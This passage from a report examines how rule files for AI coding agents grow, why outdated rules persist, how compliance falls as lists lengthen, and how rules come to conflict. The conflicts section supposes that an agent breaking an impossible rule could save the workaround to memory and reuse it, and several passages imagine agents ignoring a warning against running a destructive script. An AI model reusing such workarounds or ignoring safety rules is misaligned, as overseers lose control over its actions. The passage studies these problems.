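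Wholesale rewrites, which Chakrabarti defines as single edits that remove at least three quarters of a file's instructions, account for 67.2% of all removed instructions. The typical rewrite removed 52 instructions and added 12, and almost a third of rewrites left the file empty. A maintainer can make such an edit without judging each instruction separately. Only 40,355 instructions disappeared in smaller edits, where a maintainer presumably did make a judgement.

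Rewritten files start growing again. Chakrabarti could follow 52 files for ten edits before and ten edits after their first rewrite. The median file grew by 2.8% per edit before the rewrite, lost 73.1% of its instructions in the rewrite, and grew by 4.8% per edit afterward. Because the file was now much smaller, the higher percentage meant only about half as many instructions added per edit as before, and after ten edits the median file was still 60.7% below its old size. Some of the regrowth undid the rewrite. Of the later additions that restated something the file had once contained, 60% restored an instruction lost in a rewrite.

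### Why deleting is harder than adding

Adding a rule takes a minute, and the benefit often shows quickly. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) assessed 160 rule changes in open-source projects and found that the projects' code and other files complied with the rule 49% of the time before the change and 72% after.

Deleting a rule brings little benefit and can do serious harm. Suppose a new developer finds "Never run `reset-db`" in the rule file a year after the accident. Removing the line would shorten every session's context very slightly, but if the script can still reach the live database, the team could lose its customer records. The developer would have to find out elsewhere whether the rule is still needed, because the line includes no explanation.

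The developer could remove the rule and see whether anything goes wrong. In Chakrabarti's model, a rule is surplus if removing it doesn't make the agent less likely to meet any requirement. But two rules can prevent the same accident. If the file also contains "Ask before emptying any table", either rule alone might be enough, so each looks unnecessary when the developer removes only that one. If the developer removes both, the agent empties the tables. To rule out every such combination, the developer would have to test every subset of the rules. A file with *n* rules has 2ⁿ subsets, which for the median file's 39 rules is about 550 billion.

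That number is a worst case. Removing one rule at a time, and retesting before removing the next, takes far fewer tests, but it works only if the tests reproduce the rare situations the rules guard against. If the reason for a rule was recorded, the developer can skip most of this testing. After reading that `reset-db` emptied the live tables because the development settings pointed to them, the developer knows to check those settings.

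However, the reasons for rules are usually lost. People forget why they wrote a line or leave the project, and an agent that wrote one loses that context when the session ends. Chakrabarti found phrases such as "because" and "so that" in only 0.9% of the instructions. This is probably an undercount, since Zarzycki found reasons more often, but either way most rules have no stated reason.

### From lost rationales to steady growth

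Chakrabarti assumes that a maintainer deletes a rule only if the rationale is still recoverable and the rule turns out to be surplus. The deletion hazard, which is the chance that a rule of a given age is deleted at the next edit, is then roughly the product of two probabilities:

h(a) ≈ ρ(a) × s(a)

Here *a* is the rule's age, counted in edits to the file, ρ(a) is the probability that someone can still recover the rationale, and s(a) is the probability that the rule is surplus. Chakrabarti assumes that ρ falls by the same proportion with each edit, so ρ(a) = e^(−ba), where *b* is the rate of forgetting. The best fit to the repositories has a constant s of 0.072 and b = 0.222, so half of the remaining rationales are lost every 3.1 edits. These values give the following hazards and survival rates.

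| Age of the rule, in edits | Chance of deletion at that age | Share of rules surviving to that age |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8% | 94.2% |
| 2 | 4.6% | 89.9% |
| 5 | 2.4% | 82.0% |
| 10 | 0.8% | 76.9% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 74.8% |
| No limit | 0% | 74.5% |

A rule reaches age *a* only if it survives every edit up to then, so the share that survives is

S(a) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(a)).

If the file gains *A* rules per edit, its expected size after *t* edits is the sum of what remains from each edit:

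E|Dₜ| = A × [S(0) + S(1) + … + S(t − 1)].

With a constant hazard, S(a) would fall towards zero and the sum would approach a limit. The file would stop growing once deletions matched additions. But when the hazard shrinks by a fixed proportion at each edit, all the hazards together add up to a finite number, and S(a) levels off above zero. Call that level S. Every edit then leaves A × S rules that nobody will ever delete individually, and the total becomes

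E|Dₜ| = A × S × t + O(1).

The last term, O(1), stands for an amount that stays below a fixed limit however long the file exists. It covers recently added rules that somebody will delete later.

If a team adds five rules per edit and S = 0.745, after 40 edits it will have written 200 rules, of which about 149 (5 × 0.745 × 40) are permanent. The file will also hold about six rules that will eventually be deleted, for an expected length of about 155. If the hazard stayed at 5.8% instead of falling, the file would level off at about 87 rules.

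Chakrabarti calls this "catastrophic remembering", after catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old skills as it learns new ones. "Permanent" has a narrow meaning here because the formula leaves out wholesale rewrites, which in practice remove many rules that nobody deletes one by one.

### Other explanations for the falling hazard

Rules could become harder to delete with age for reasons other than a lost rationale, and some common ideas about why people delete rules predict that older rules are easier to delete. Chakrabarti compared four alternative explanations with the data.

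| Explanation | What it predicts | What Chakrabarti found |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements go out of date | The hazard rises with age | The hazard falls |
| The project moves on to other concerns | The hazard rises with age | The hazard falls |
| Weak rules disappear early and sturdy ones remain | The hazard falls in a particular curve | That curve fits worse than steady forgetting |
| Maintainers spread a fixed effort over a growing file | The number of deletions stays flat as the file grows | Deletions rise, though less than in proportion to length |

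Outdated requirements and changing concerns can't mainly explain the pattern, although both may occur and be hidden by forgetting. Limited effort seems to explain part of it, but can't explain all of it, because the hazard still falls with age among files of similar length.

The idea that weak rules disappear early is harder to dismiss. If maintainers quickly remove bad rules, the old ones that remain will mostly be good, and the hazard will fall even if everyone remembers every rationale. Chakrabarti rejects this explanation in the main analysis because its curve fits the data worse than a constant hazard does. However, a second way of combining the repositories puts the two explanations much closer, with a fit of 0.543 for early removal and 0.658 for steady forgetting, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The model can also estimate only the product of ρ and s from the data, so a falling share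 of surplus rules would look the same as a falling share of recoverable rationales.

Data on who deletes rules are better evidence that rules persist because people forget the reasons for them. The person who wrote an instruction deletes it 1.33 times as often as other people do, and is also the most likely to remember why it is there. A rule's usefulness shouldn't depend on who is editing the file, so it shouldn't explain this difference. But people may also hesitate to delete a colleague's rule out of politeness or caution. The field data are consistent with files growing because rationales are lost, but some old rules may remain because they are still useful.

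### An experiment with recorded rationales

Chakrabarti therefore ran an experiment in which some maintainers had rationales and others did not. It used IFEval, a set of writing tasks whose requirements a program can check, such as using no commas or writing exactly three sentences. Chakrabarti hid the requirements and kept only a vague description of each task. One model, the executor, did the writing. Another, the maintainer, tried to work out the hidden requirements and list them as instructions for the executor. Both were Claude Haiku 4.5.

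In each round, the executor answered one task and a program checked two of the hidden requirements. If the answer failed, the maintainer learned only the general kind of failure, such as a wrong number of sentences. It could then add or delete instructions but not reword them. Each round started with a new maintainer that had no memory of earlier rounds, like a new session of a coding agent.

Some maintainers could attach a comment to each instruction for their successors, recording the failure behind it, a guess about the requirement, what result would disprove that guess, and which guesses earlier failures had ruled out. The executor never saw the comments. The table shows the results after 51 rounds in 184 task settings. "Excess" is the length of the list compared with IFEval's original instructions, which numbered 2.2 on average.

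| Comments available to the maintainer | Instructions at the end | Excess | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.6 | 211.3% | 44.0% |
| Generic text | 5.3 | 147.9% | 42.6% |
| Recorded rationales | 2.2 | 1.4% | 44.0% |

With rationales, the lists stayed at about the right length but did not contain the right instructions, since the original instructions met 85.6% of the requirements. The rationales helped maintainers delete instructions that weren't working, but didn't help them find ones that were.

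In a shorter experiment of 15 rounds, maintainers that wrote comments but could not read them achieved a little under half of the reduction in list length, so some of the benefit seems to come from having to state a reason. When maintainers read comments from unrelated tasks, their lists became just as short as with the proper comments, but the executor met 5.1 percentage points fewer requirements, evidently because the maintainers had deleted useful instructions.

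Almost all of the reduction disappeared when maintainers wrote free-form rationales instead of filling in the set fields. A remark like "added after the database problem" may therefore be of little use to a later maintainer, who could check a statement like "the development settings pointed to the live database." But Chakrabarti tried at least five other formats on this kind of task before choosing the final one, so its advantage may be smaller on other kinds of task.

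Growth also depended heavily on which model maintained the list. After 15 rounds without recorded rationales, lists had grown to 1.7 times their original length with Haiku 4.5, 3.1 times with Sonnet 5, and 6.7 times with the stronger Opus 5. With rationales, the Haiku and Sonnet lists ended close to their original length. Rationales reduced growth the most for Opus in absolute terms, but its lists still ended at about 3.2 times their original length.

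The tasks leave out much of what makes real rules hard to delete. The lists needed only two or three instructions, the requirements never changed, and each requirement came up often. A maintainer that deleted a useful instruction would soon see the failure return, whereas a developer who deletes the warning about `reset-db` may not see a failure for a year.

### Pruning real rule files

Chakrabarti also tried the method on rule files from 11 repositories whose maintainers had later rewritten them. Claude Opus 5.5 read each repository's history up to the rewrite and reconstructed a rationale for every instruction. Claude Sonnet 5 then pruned the old file once with those rationales and once without them. Haiku 4.5 attempted 37 tasks from the repositories' later history with each version of the file, and two other models judged how many instructions from the maintainers' rewritten file Haiku's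 work had followed.

| Rule file | Average number of instructions | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the rewrite | 111.4 | 42.1% |
| After the maintainers' own rewrite | 27.4 | 37.5% |
| Pruned without rationales | 104.7 | 37.6% |
| Pruned with rationales | 92.4 | 44.2% |

In Chakrabarti's headline result, pruning with rationales improved instruction-following by 17.7% over the maintainers' own rewrite. The gain over leaving the file alone was only 2.1 percentage points, which could easily be chance in a single run on 11 files.

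The comparison also gave one pruner much better information, because the reconstructed rationales included what had happened since each instruction appeared and what a maintainer should do about it next. Sonnet was therefore partly following a stronger model's advice, and the experiment can't separate the effect of that advice from the value of knowing the original reason. The work was also simpler than a real coding session, because Haiku received a short description of each change and at most four files, and answered in a single response.

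The maintainers' own rewrites in the table cut the files by three quarters, and the agent then followed fewer of the remaining instructions than when it had the long version. This is surprising because compliance usually falls as a list gets longer. The sample is too small to explain why it happened, but the result is a reason not to assume that a drastic cut will help.

### Files that nobody edits

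Data on an older kind of rule file seem to contradict this pattern. *A Study of Cursorrules Files in GitHub Open Source Projects* (Sun, Akhoundali and colleagues, 2026) collected 12,110 .cursorrules files, the original rule files of the code editor Cursor. It found that 67.3% had never changed after creation and 16.1% had changed only once. About half of the later edits affected fewer than ten lines.

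These files mostly belonged to very small projects. Of the repositories, 68.5% had only one maintainer, and the median repository had only 29 commits (saved changes) in total. Sun and colleagues suspect that many were toy projects for trying out Cursor or learning programming. Cursor also replaced the format in February 2025, so some owners probably moved their rules to a new file and left the old one unchanged.

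The two findings are compatible because Chakrabarti measured growth only in files with at least two versions, which excludes files that were never edited. Most instruction sets had changed in the more popular projects that Zarzycki examined. Files seem to grow where people keep using and correcting an agent, which is also where failure notes come from.

Failure notes may account for only part of the growth. Most developers in the survey by Cai and colleagues said they changed rules to correct an AI's errors. But across the 1,540 rule changes in the histories of 83 projects, the most common reasons were to cover more of the project's context (29%) and to add detail to existing guidance (26%). Developers may remember annoying failures better than routine updates, or they may save a change without mentioning the failure that prompted it. Chakrabarti counted every kind of instruction, so the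 growth figures don't show how fast failure notes accumulate.

### Written rules in universities

Researchers who study organisations have long asked whether rules multiply by themselves. Schulz (1998) tested this with records of rule-making over time at a large American research university. As the number of rules rose, the university created new ones more slowly. Schulz suggests that an organisation with many rules already has a set response to most problems, so it meets fewer new situations, which are the main reason for writing rules.

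Additions to rule files for agents don't slow down in this way. In Chakrabarti's data, a file twice as long gained about 10% more instructions per edit. But each time a file's number of versions doubled, the share of additions that resembled nothing in its past fell by 5.9 percentage points. So people may be running out of new subjects, as Schulz's theory would predict, while still adding instructions about old ones. One possible reason is that agents don't reliably follow their notes. A developer who sees an old mistake again may write a second note about it, whereas a university that already has a rule would be more likely to enforce it.

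*The Dynamics of Rules* (March, Schulz and Zhou, 2000) provides the longest record, tracing Stanford University's administrative and academic rules from 1891 to 1987. Vakkuri (2002) reports in a Finnish review of the book, *Organisaation sääntöjärjestelmän kehittyminen, esimerkkinä Stanfordin yliopisto*, that more rules appeared than disappeared, but the growth was not exponential. New administrative rules tended to follow specific problems, such as cuts in public funding or new government regulation. The number of rules did not simply follow the size of the university, and the disappearance of old rules made room for new ones.

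Stanford's rules didn't grow exponentially, which is consistent with the linear growth that Chakrabarti's model predicts. Stanford differed more from the developers surveyed by Cai and colleagues in how it maintained its rules. People at Stanford revised them, and the more often they had changed a rule, the more likely they were to change it again. The developers usually added a new prohibition instead, which leaves two rules on the same subject in the file, and a later maintainer has to work out whether both are needed.

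### Safety clutter

The closest parallel to failure notes is in workplace safety, where many procedures also began as responses to accidents. In 2018, Rae and colleagues introduced the term "safety clutter" for procedures, documents and activities carried out in the name of safety that do not make work safer. They argued that clutter builds up because safety work is easier to add than to remove, and because accidents and outside pressure often lead to additions, while few events lead to a review. NASA's lessons database had the same imbalance, since reviewers checked each lesson before it went in but never afterwards.

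They also described three ways in which clutter arises. Organisations duplicate an existing check, write out a simple precaution in too much detail, or apply a rule outside the setting it was meant for, as when office staff have to follow procedures designed for dangerous fieldwork. The third error also occurs when a failure note loses its scope.

Later studies have mostly asked people in the construction industry about the growth of safety rules. For *Safety clutter* (2026), Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues held three full-day discussions with 29 safety experts and spent about 200 hours with crews on 11 building sites. Participants said that a serious accident often led to blanket requirements for everyone, including repeats of training that workers had already taken. One field leader complained that managers add procedures after an accident without asking why the existing ones failed.

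*Decluttering Safety* (Lim, Lingard and colleagues, 2025) reports similar accounts from 18 interviews in Australia. An employers' representative said written safety plans had grown to between 60 and 90 pages, so nobody read them. Companies responded by giving workers another card to fill in, covering the same hazards. Developers do much the same when they repeat a rule in capital letters because the agent overlooked it in a long file.

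These studies record what people think of their procedures but do not measure whether the procedures prevent injuries. Someone who finds a form tedious may be wrong about its value. But the interviews point to a cause that Chakrabarti's model leaves out. One company in the Australian study required its drivers to fill in a journey form, and kept requiring it after installing equipment that reported every vehicle's position in real time. The company seems to have remembered what the form was for, but it never checked whether the form still added anything.

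Recording the reason for a rule helps little if nobody rereads it to consider deleting the rule. Chakrabarti's maintainers reviewed the whole list in every round because that was their task, but a developer usually opens a rule file to add something. Adding a rule may also require less evidence than removing one. In myosh's *How organisations accumulate safety clutter and how to reduce it*, Mohammed Ibrahim Shire, a safety researcher at Griffith University, says the organisations studied demanded no evidence before adding a safety activity but strong evidence before removing one.

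Caution about removing rules has some justification. Lim and colleagues point out that nobody has tested what happens when an organisation removes supposed clutter, and that some of it may be protecting people. Raheemy and colleagues suggest first finding the wasteful part of an activity, since one that is badly timed or aimed at the wrong people can often be fixed, and only an incorrect or obsolete one must be removed. For a failure note, that would often mean narrowing its scope instead of deleting it.

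Chakrabarti warns that automatic pruning will sometimes remove instructions that were added for a real reason, and recommends that a person approve deletions and that pruning tools leave safety-relevant instructions alone. Under that policy, "Never run `reset-db`" would stay in the file until someone confirmed that the script could no longer reach live data.

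## What a long rule list costs

Suppose all 39 rules in a median-length file apply to a task and none of them conflict. If an agent follows each rule 99% of the time, independently of the others, it follows all 39 in 68% of its runs (0.99³⁹). At 98% per rule, it follows them all in 45% of runs.

This calculation doesn't yet include dilution, the fall in compliance with each rule as the number of rules rises. It assumes that compliance with each rule stays the same, so a longer list only gives the agent more chances to miss something. With dilution, adding a line about comment style also makes the agent slightly more likely to ignore the warning about `reset-db` and run the script.

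### Why rules do not fail independently

One mistake can break several rules. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models on 36 requirements. When a model wrote the wrong number of sentences, it also broke every other rule that depended on the sentence count. If failures cluster like this, more runs have no failures, so multiplying the pass rates of the individual rules underestimates how often a model follows all of them. With few rules, the models did clearly better than this product predicts, but with twelve rules the gap was only about one percentage point.

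Rules also differ in difficulty. Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, found that GPT-4o, given a single rule, avoided commas every time but met one kind of character-count requirement only 62% of the time. According to their results for longer lists, cited in Kutomanov's *Instruction Capacity* (2026), GPT-4o followed a rule 94% of the time when it was the only one and 85% when there were ten, and it followed all ten in 21% of its answers. Had compliance stayed at 94%, it would have followed all ten in about 54%. Dilution therefore seems to account for much of the decline, but some of it may come from rules that are hard to satisfy together. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, call such tension between rules an important factor, so tests that only count rules may overstate how much a list's length reduces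 compliance.

In a real session, most of the 39 rules probably don't apply. If only ten do, an agent that follows each one 99% of the time follows all ten in 90% of its sessions. But 99% is optimistic. *ZORO* (2026) tested a tool for making coding agents follow rules. Without the tool, agents followed 59% of the rules about how to write code and only 35% of the rules about how to work, such as asking for confirmation before a destructive action. Most notes about accidents are rules about how to work.

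### Measurements of dilution

Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked five models to write short essays that had to follow between 10 and 160 rules. Five rules applied to every essay, including a word-count range and an exact closing sentence, and the rest required or banned particular words. A program checked every rule. The table shows the share of essays that followed every rule. Each figure is based on 160 essays.

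| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

Sonnet 5 followed each rule less reliably, on average, as the list grew. With ten rules, 93.8% of its essays were flawless, which implies that it followed each rule about 99.4% of the time. At that rate, 77% of its essays would have been flawless with 40 rules and 60% with 80. Only 23.8% were flawless with 40 rules, which implies about 96.5% compliance per rule. Compliance with comparable rules probably fell further, because the five fixed rules were harder than the others and made up a smaller part of the longer lists. The model's attention may not be the only cause, since fitting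 dozens of required words into a short essay is also a harder writing task.

The zeros also make compliance look worse than it is. An agent that followed each of 160 rules 97% of the time would follow about 155 of them in an average answer, yet fewer than 1% of its answers would follow all 160. Whether that is acceptable depends on which five it misses. Changing the list's layout didn't prevent the collapse. Moving the list from the system prompt to the user's message changed compliance by up to 8.7 points with 160 rules, but in opposite directions for different models. Eliav suggests splitting a list of about 40 simultaneous rules across steps or adding a checking pass, but hasn't tested either remedy.

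Kutomanov tested GPT-4o mini on a task in which rules don't compete for space in one text. The model had to copy lists of unrelated words, and each rule required it to replace one word with another wherever it appeared. The experiment covered 642,430 replacements. Other things being equal, each doubling of the number of rules cut the odds of a correct replacement by about 35%, with no plateau between one rule and 128. At this rate, a model that was right 99% of the time with one rule would be right about 83% of the time with 128. With 256 rules, the model lost the structure of its answer in all nine attempts.

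How often the rules applied mattered even more than how many there were. Accuracy fell little when few words needed replacing, but when every word did, the odds of success fell far more than they did when the list grew from one rule to 128. A list of rarely needed warnings may therefore reduce accuracy less than the same number of rules that apply to every line of code. GPT-4o mini dates from July 2024, so its capacity of about 37 rules at 95% accuracy is no guide to how many rules current agents can follow.

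An earlier benchmark, IFScale, used longer lists. Jaroslawicz and colleagues, who published it in July 2025, had 20 models write a business report containing between 10 and 500 given words. According to Kutomanov's summary, even the best models included only 68% of the 500 words, and most errors were omissions. Some models' accuracy fell steadily as the list grew, while others, such as OpenAI's o3, were almost perfect up to a certain number of words and then declined quickly. A developer who tested one of the latter with only a short list would not have seen the decline.

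Dilution is harder to find in ordinary rule files. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, ran 1,650 Claude Code sessions, most of them with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rule file told the agent to begin every function with a specific comment. The agent complied in 60% of functions with a 25-line file, 65% with 100 lines, 68% with 250 and 64% with 500, so length had no detectable effect. The experiment had about a 30% chance of missing a real difference of ten percentage points.

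This result is compatible with the others, because McMillan measured a single easy rule and filled the longer files with typical project information, so the agent didn't have to satisfy hundreds of demands at once. Even with the 25-line file, the agent left out the comment in two functions out of five, which is more worrying. Compliance also varied with the task, from 45% when the agent reorganised existing code to 71% when it built a new page of similar size. Within a session, the odds of compliance fell by an average of 5.6% with each further function, although McMillan noticed this pattern only during the analysis and it differed between tasks. Shortening a file may do little to help if the agent stops following a rule halfway through a session.

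### A model of what to keep

How long should a file be if every extra rule may weaken the others? Liu, Yang and Zhao (2026), in *Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents*, treat this as a problem of choosing products for a shelf with limited space. A curator, who may be a person or a program, picks a set of rules S from a pool of candidates. The value of the file per session is

R(S) = Σ wᵢ qᵢ(S) − κC(S),

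where the sum runs over the rules in the file. The weight wᵢ is the chance that rule *i* is relevant in a session multiplied by the gain from following it, and qᵢ(S) is the probability that the agent follows the rule when it is relevant, given everything else in the file. C(S) is the file's length in tokens, and κ is the cost of loading one token. The curator tries to make R(S) as large as possible within a token budget.

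The model assumes that adding a rule never improves compliance with the others. For its main result, it also assumes limited attention: the probabilities qᵢ(S) add up to no more than some number Q, however long the file is. If the most valuable candidate has weight w, the file's total gain can't exceed w × Q, while its cost keeps rising with length. A file is therefore worth loading only if

κC(S) ≤ w × Q.

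In an example from the paper, following the best rule helps as much as loading 10,000 tokens hurts, and the agent follows at most three rules per session on average. A file longer than 30,000 tokens is therefore not worth loading, however many candidate rules there are to choose from. Few real files are close to that length. A curator who tests each rule alone and adds every one that helps will eventually exceed the limit, and each further addition increases the loss. Without dilution, adding every helpful rule would be the best policy as long as the file fitted the budget.

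The curator also has to learn each rule's value from incomplete evidence. Session logs show whether the agent followed a rule in the file, and sometimes that following it did harm, but they usually don't show how much good it did. A missing rule leaves evidence only when its absence causes a failure that somebody notices. Liu and colleagues prove that deleting the rules an agent ignores most often can remove the most valuable ones. Even if the agent obeys the `reset-db` warning only half the time, that warning could be worth more than a formatting rule the agent always obeys.

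They also work out when a curator should follow Anthropic's advice to wait until a problem occurs a second time before adding a rule. Waiting is better if the delay does less harm than the useless rules it keeps out would. That may well be true of a formatting error, but it is very unlikely to be true of a command that deletes customer records.

To test the model, Liu and colleagues took 3,200 items from real rule files and had most of them rewritten as rules about a reply's wording, which a program could check. Most rules applied to only one type of text, such as an email, so about three quarters of a file was irrelevant to any given task. The table shows how many relevant rules each model followed per task, after subtracting matches expected by chance.

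| Rules in the file | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| 40 | 3.7 | 12.7 |
| 200 | 5.0 | 23.8 |
| 800 | 3.2 | 15.9 |
| 3,200 | 0.6 | 4.0 |

Sonnet 5.5, the newest model in any of these tests, was still gaining from additional rules at realistic file lengths, while Haiku gained little beyond 80 rules. Longer files did dilute the relevant rules. Sonnet followed 91% of the relevant rules in the 40-rule file but only 5% of the same rules when they sat among all 3,200, and Haiku's rate fell from 27% to 5%. The best length also depends on the assumed price of a token. With the full pool of candidates, Sonnet's best file had 200 rules at the lowest price tested and five at the highest, so the experiment doesn't give developers a target length.

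Liu and colleagues also re-scored 5,993 IFScale responses from 24 model configurations. Compliance ranged from 92% to 100% with ten required words and from 6.7% to 68.9% with 500. It fell in every configuration, which supports the assumption of dilution. The evidence for a fixed limit on attention is weaker. With 500 required words, the strongest configuration still included about 345, and the number included had nearly stopped growing in only two of the six weakest configurations. Newer models have replaced most of those tested, so the percentages probably understate what agents can do now.

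### Whether rule files help with coding

Following rules is useful only if the rules improve the work. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents 138 tasks from 12 Python projects whose developers had written rule files. The agents attempted each task with the developers' file, with a file generated by a language model, and with no file. They also attempted 300 tasks from a standard benchmark, with and without generated files.

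Developers' files raised the share of solved tasks by 2.4 percentage points on average, while generated files lowered it by 2 points on the same projects and by half a point on the benchmark. All three differences could easily be chance. The effect on cost was clearer. Generated files made a task 20% to 23% more expensive, and developers' files made it about 19% more expensive. For Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, a developers' file raised the average cost from $1.15 to $1.30.

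Agents followed the instructions in these files, so disobedience doesn't explain the lack of improvement. When a file mentioned the package manager `uv`, agents used it 1.6 times per task, compared with less than 0.01 times otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which accounts for some of the cost. Project overviews, which were common in these files, didn't help agents reach the relevant code sooner. File length had no significant effect on success.

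*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) compared agents given no rule file, an always-loaded one, and a set of on-demand documents. In that order, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 solved 53.3%, 55.6% and 55.6% of its attempts, and Codex with GPT-5.5 solved 58.8%, 56.9% and 52.9%. The study had only 17 tasks from three projects, so it would have missed even a true 30-point effect more than 40% of the time. The near misses are more informative. Khatri attributes them to wrong design choices and bugs the agents introduced, which a fact in a rule file would not have prevented.

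By contrast, Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* that rule files made an agent faster. They had Codex recreate 124 small changes from ten projects, each with at most 100 changed lines in at most five files. With the project's AGENTS.md, the median run took 70 seconds instead of 99, and the median output was 17% shorter. They didn't check whether the changes were correct, but they did look at 50 of them to make sure the agent had made a serious attempt.

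The disagreement between Lulla and colleagues and Gloaguen and colleagues more likely comes from their tasks and files than from their choice of agent. Gloaguen and colleagues also tested Codex, with the closely related GPT-5.2, and found that it took more steps with rule files. Khatri suggests that such disagreements arise because a task that is informative for one agent may be too easy or too hard for another. That could explain differences in success, but Lulla and colleagues measured only time and tokens. They used only small changes and chose files that described the project's structure and conventions, which they think may have saved the agent some exploration. Gloaguen and colleagues found no such saving, so this part of the disagreement remains open.

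The content of a rule file also affects how much work the agent does. A rule to run more tests adds work, while a warning about slow tests can reduce it. In one of Khatri's projects, the rule file warned that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With the warning always loaded, Claude ran the full suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7 and finished about 24% sooner. The comparison covers only five tasks and wasn't part of the original plan, but one would expect a good failure note to help in this way, making the agent more efficient without changing the share of tasks it solves.

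These studies measured success by testing whether the code worked, so an agent could follow every safety rule without scoring any higher. None of the studies measured rare safety failures, and they were too small to do so. If an agent without the warning would run `reset-db` on live data once in 1,000 sessions, Khatri's 288 runs would most likely contain no such accident, with or without the warning. A rule file adds cost to every session. At the extra 15 cents per task that Claude Code incurred, that comes to $150 over 1,000 sessions, which is cheap if one line in the file saves the customer records. The greater risk of a long file is that the agent overlooks that line.

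## When rules contradict each other or the facts

An agent can notice every rule in its file and still break one, because two rules may require incompatible things. A rule can also conflict with the user's request or with the current code.

### Four kinds of conflict

Two rules directly contradict each other when the agent can never follow both. In *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026), dos Santos, Costa and colleagues give an example from Inkline, an open-source project for building web interfaces. One of its rules is to place components in `packages/ui/components`, but its steps for creating a component put it in `packages/components`.

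Other rules clash only on certain tasks. In February 2026, Claude Code's system prompt included an order to "ALWAYS use" TodoWrite, a to-do list tool. Its instructions for committing changes and opening pull requests (proposals to merge a change into a project) included the words "NEVER use TodoWrite". *Arbiter* (Mason, 2026) classes this as a direct contradiction, but an agent can follow both orders until it has to do one of those two tasks.

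A rule can also conflict with a user's request. Suppose a user asks the agent to rebuild a test database with `reset-db`, but the rule file contains "Never run `reset-db`". The user may have forgotten the rule or be making a deliberate exception, and the agent can't tell which from the request.

Finally, a rule can become outdated. Suppose a team writes "Store customer numbers as integers" after an agent saved them as text and broke a report. A year later, the team switches to text because some new customer numbers contain letters. An agent that still follows the rule will cause a new failure.

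### How separate incidents produce conflicts

Developers usually write a failure note with a single incident in mind. Some months after the `reset-db` accident, an agent might waste an afternoon on a test that fails only because of leftover data. The developer then adds "Always start from a clean test database." Each note makes sense for its own incident, but following both would require the agent to empty a database without using the script made for that purpose.

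The developer would have to compare the new note with every rule already in the file to catch the clash. A file with *n* rules has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 741 pairs for the median file's 39 rules and 8,515 for a file with 131. Checking every pair can still miss a conflict. If the file also contains "Never delete rows by hand," any two of the three rules are compatible, but the agent may be unable to follow all three.

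In 1997 the psychologist James Reason, who studied how people contribute to accidents, described how safety rules become more restrictive over time. He returned to the subject in *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour* (Reason, 2008). Organisations keep amending their procedures after accidents, usually by banning an action that contributed to one. The range of permitted actions therefore shrinks, but the range of actions needed to do the job may not, so eventually some jobs can't be done within the rules.

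Reason's example comes from British Rail, where workers called shunters coupled wagons together. An engine pushed one set of wagons towards another, and the rule book forbade the shunter to stand between them until they had stopped. But some coupling shackles were so short that they reached only at the moment of contact, when the buffers, the sprung pads at the ends of the wagons, were compressed. The only immediate way to couple those wagons was to stand between them as they came together. Reason reports that in British Rail's last years, an unacceptable number of shunters died each year, trapped between the buffers.

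He adds that people who first break a rule out of necessity often find the forbidden method easier and make a habit of it. So when a rule is impossible to follow on some jobs, people may also stop following it on jobs where they easily could. An agent that forgets each session can't form a habit in the same way, but it could save a workaround to its agent memory and reuse it.

Two rules in Claude Code's system prompt may have left the agent too few ways to work with files. Planning mode restricted the file-editing tools, while a general rule forbade the agent to handle files through the command line. Mason calls the result a "dead zone" that the prompt never mentions. This may have mattered little in practice, since an agent that is only planning has less need to edit files.

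Conflicts can also begin as harmless repetition. The same prompt contained three slightly different versions of an instruction to read a file before editing it. These agreed, but someone who later changes one may not know about the others. Repeated failure notes about one mistake can come to contradict each other in the same way.

### How often rule files conflict

dos Santos and colleagues collected the rule files of 100 popular open-source projects in January 2026. A language model flagged conflicting instructions in 28 of them, and the first author read the flagged passages and confirmed 16. So at least one file in six contained a contradiction, if that one reader judged correctly. The true share may be higher, because nobody checked the 72 unflagged files by hand. The search also covered only contradictions within a single file, which leaves out conflicts with requests and with the code.

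The 16 files included 13 of the 42 files with 200 lines or more (31%) and 3 of the 58 shorter ones (5%). A difference like this is expected just because long files contain more pairs, but long files may also be older or have more authors.

Mason examined the system prompts of the coding agents Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. These prompts are vendor instructions, not failure notes, but they also grow as different people add to them. Mason divided Claude Code's prompt into 56 blocks and labelled 21 problems by hand. Four were contradictions, all about TodoWrite, and 13 were repetitions.

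The comparison between vendors is much weaker. It rests on 152 observations that language models made about the three prompts, and Mason kept no record of a human checking each one. One observation is that Gemini CLI was told to explain every tool call in a sentence beforehand and also to keep its output under three lines. It could not follow both rules in a task with many calls. However, Mason had assembled that prompt with every optional section switched on, so ordinary users may not have had both rules.

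Mason analysed only the text and did not test whether the contradictions changed what the agents did. A sensible reader would treat the ban on TodoWrite as an exception to the general order. Counts like these measure how often a file contains incompatible wording, which is probably more often than the wording causes a failure.

### One clash, two interpretations

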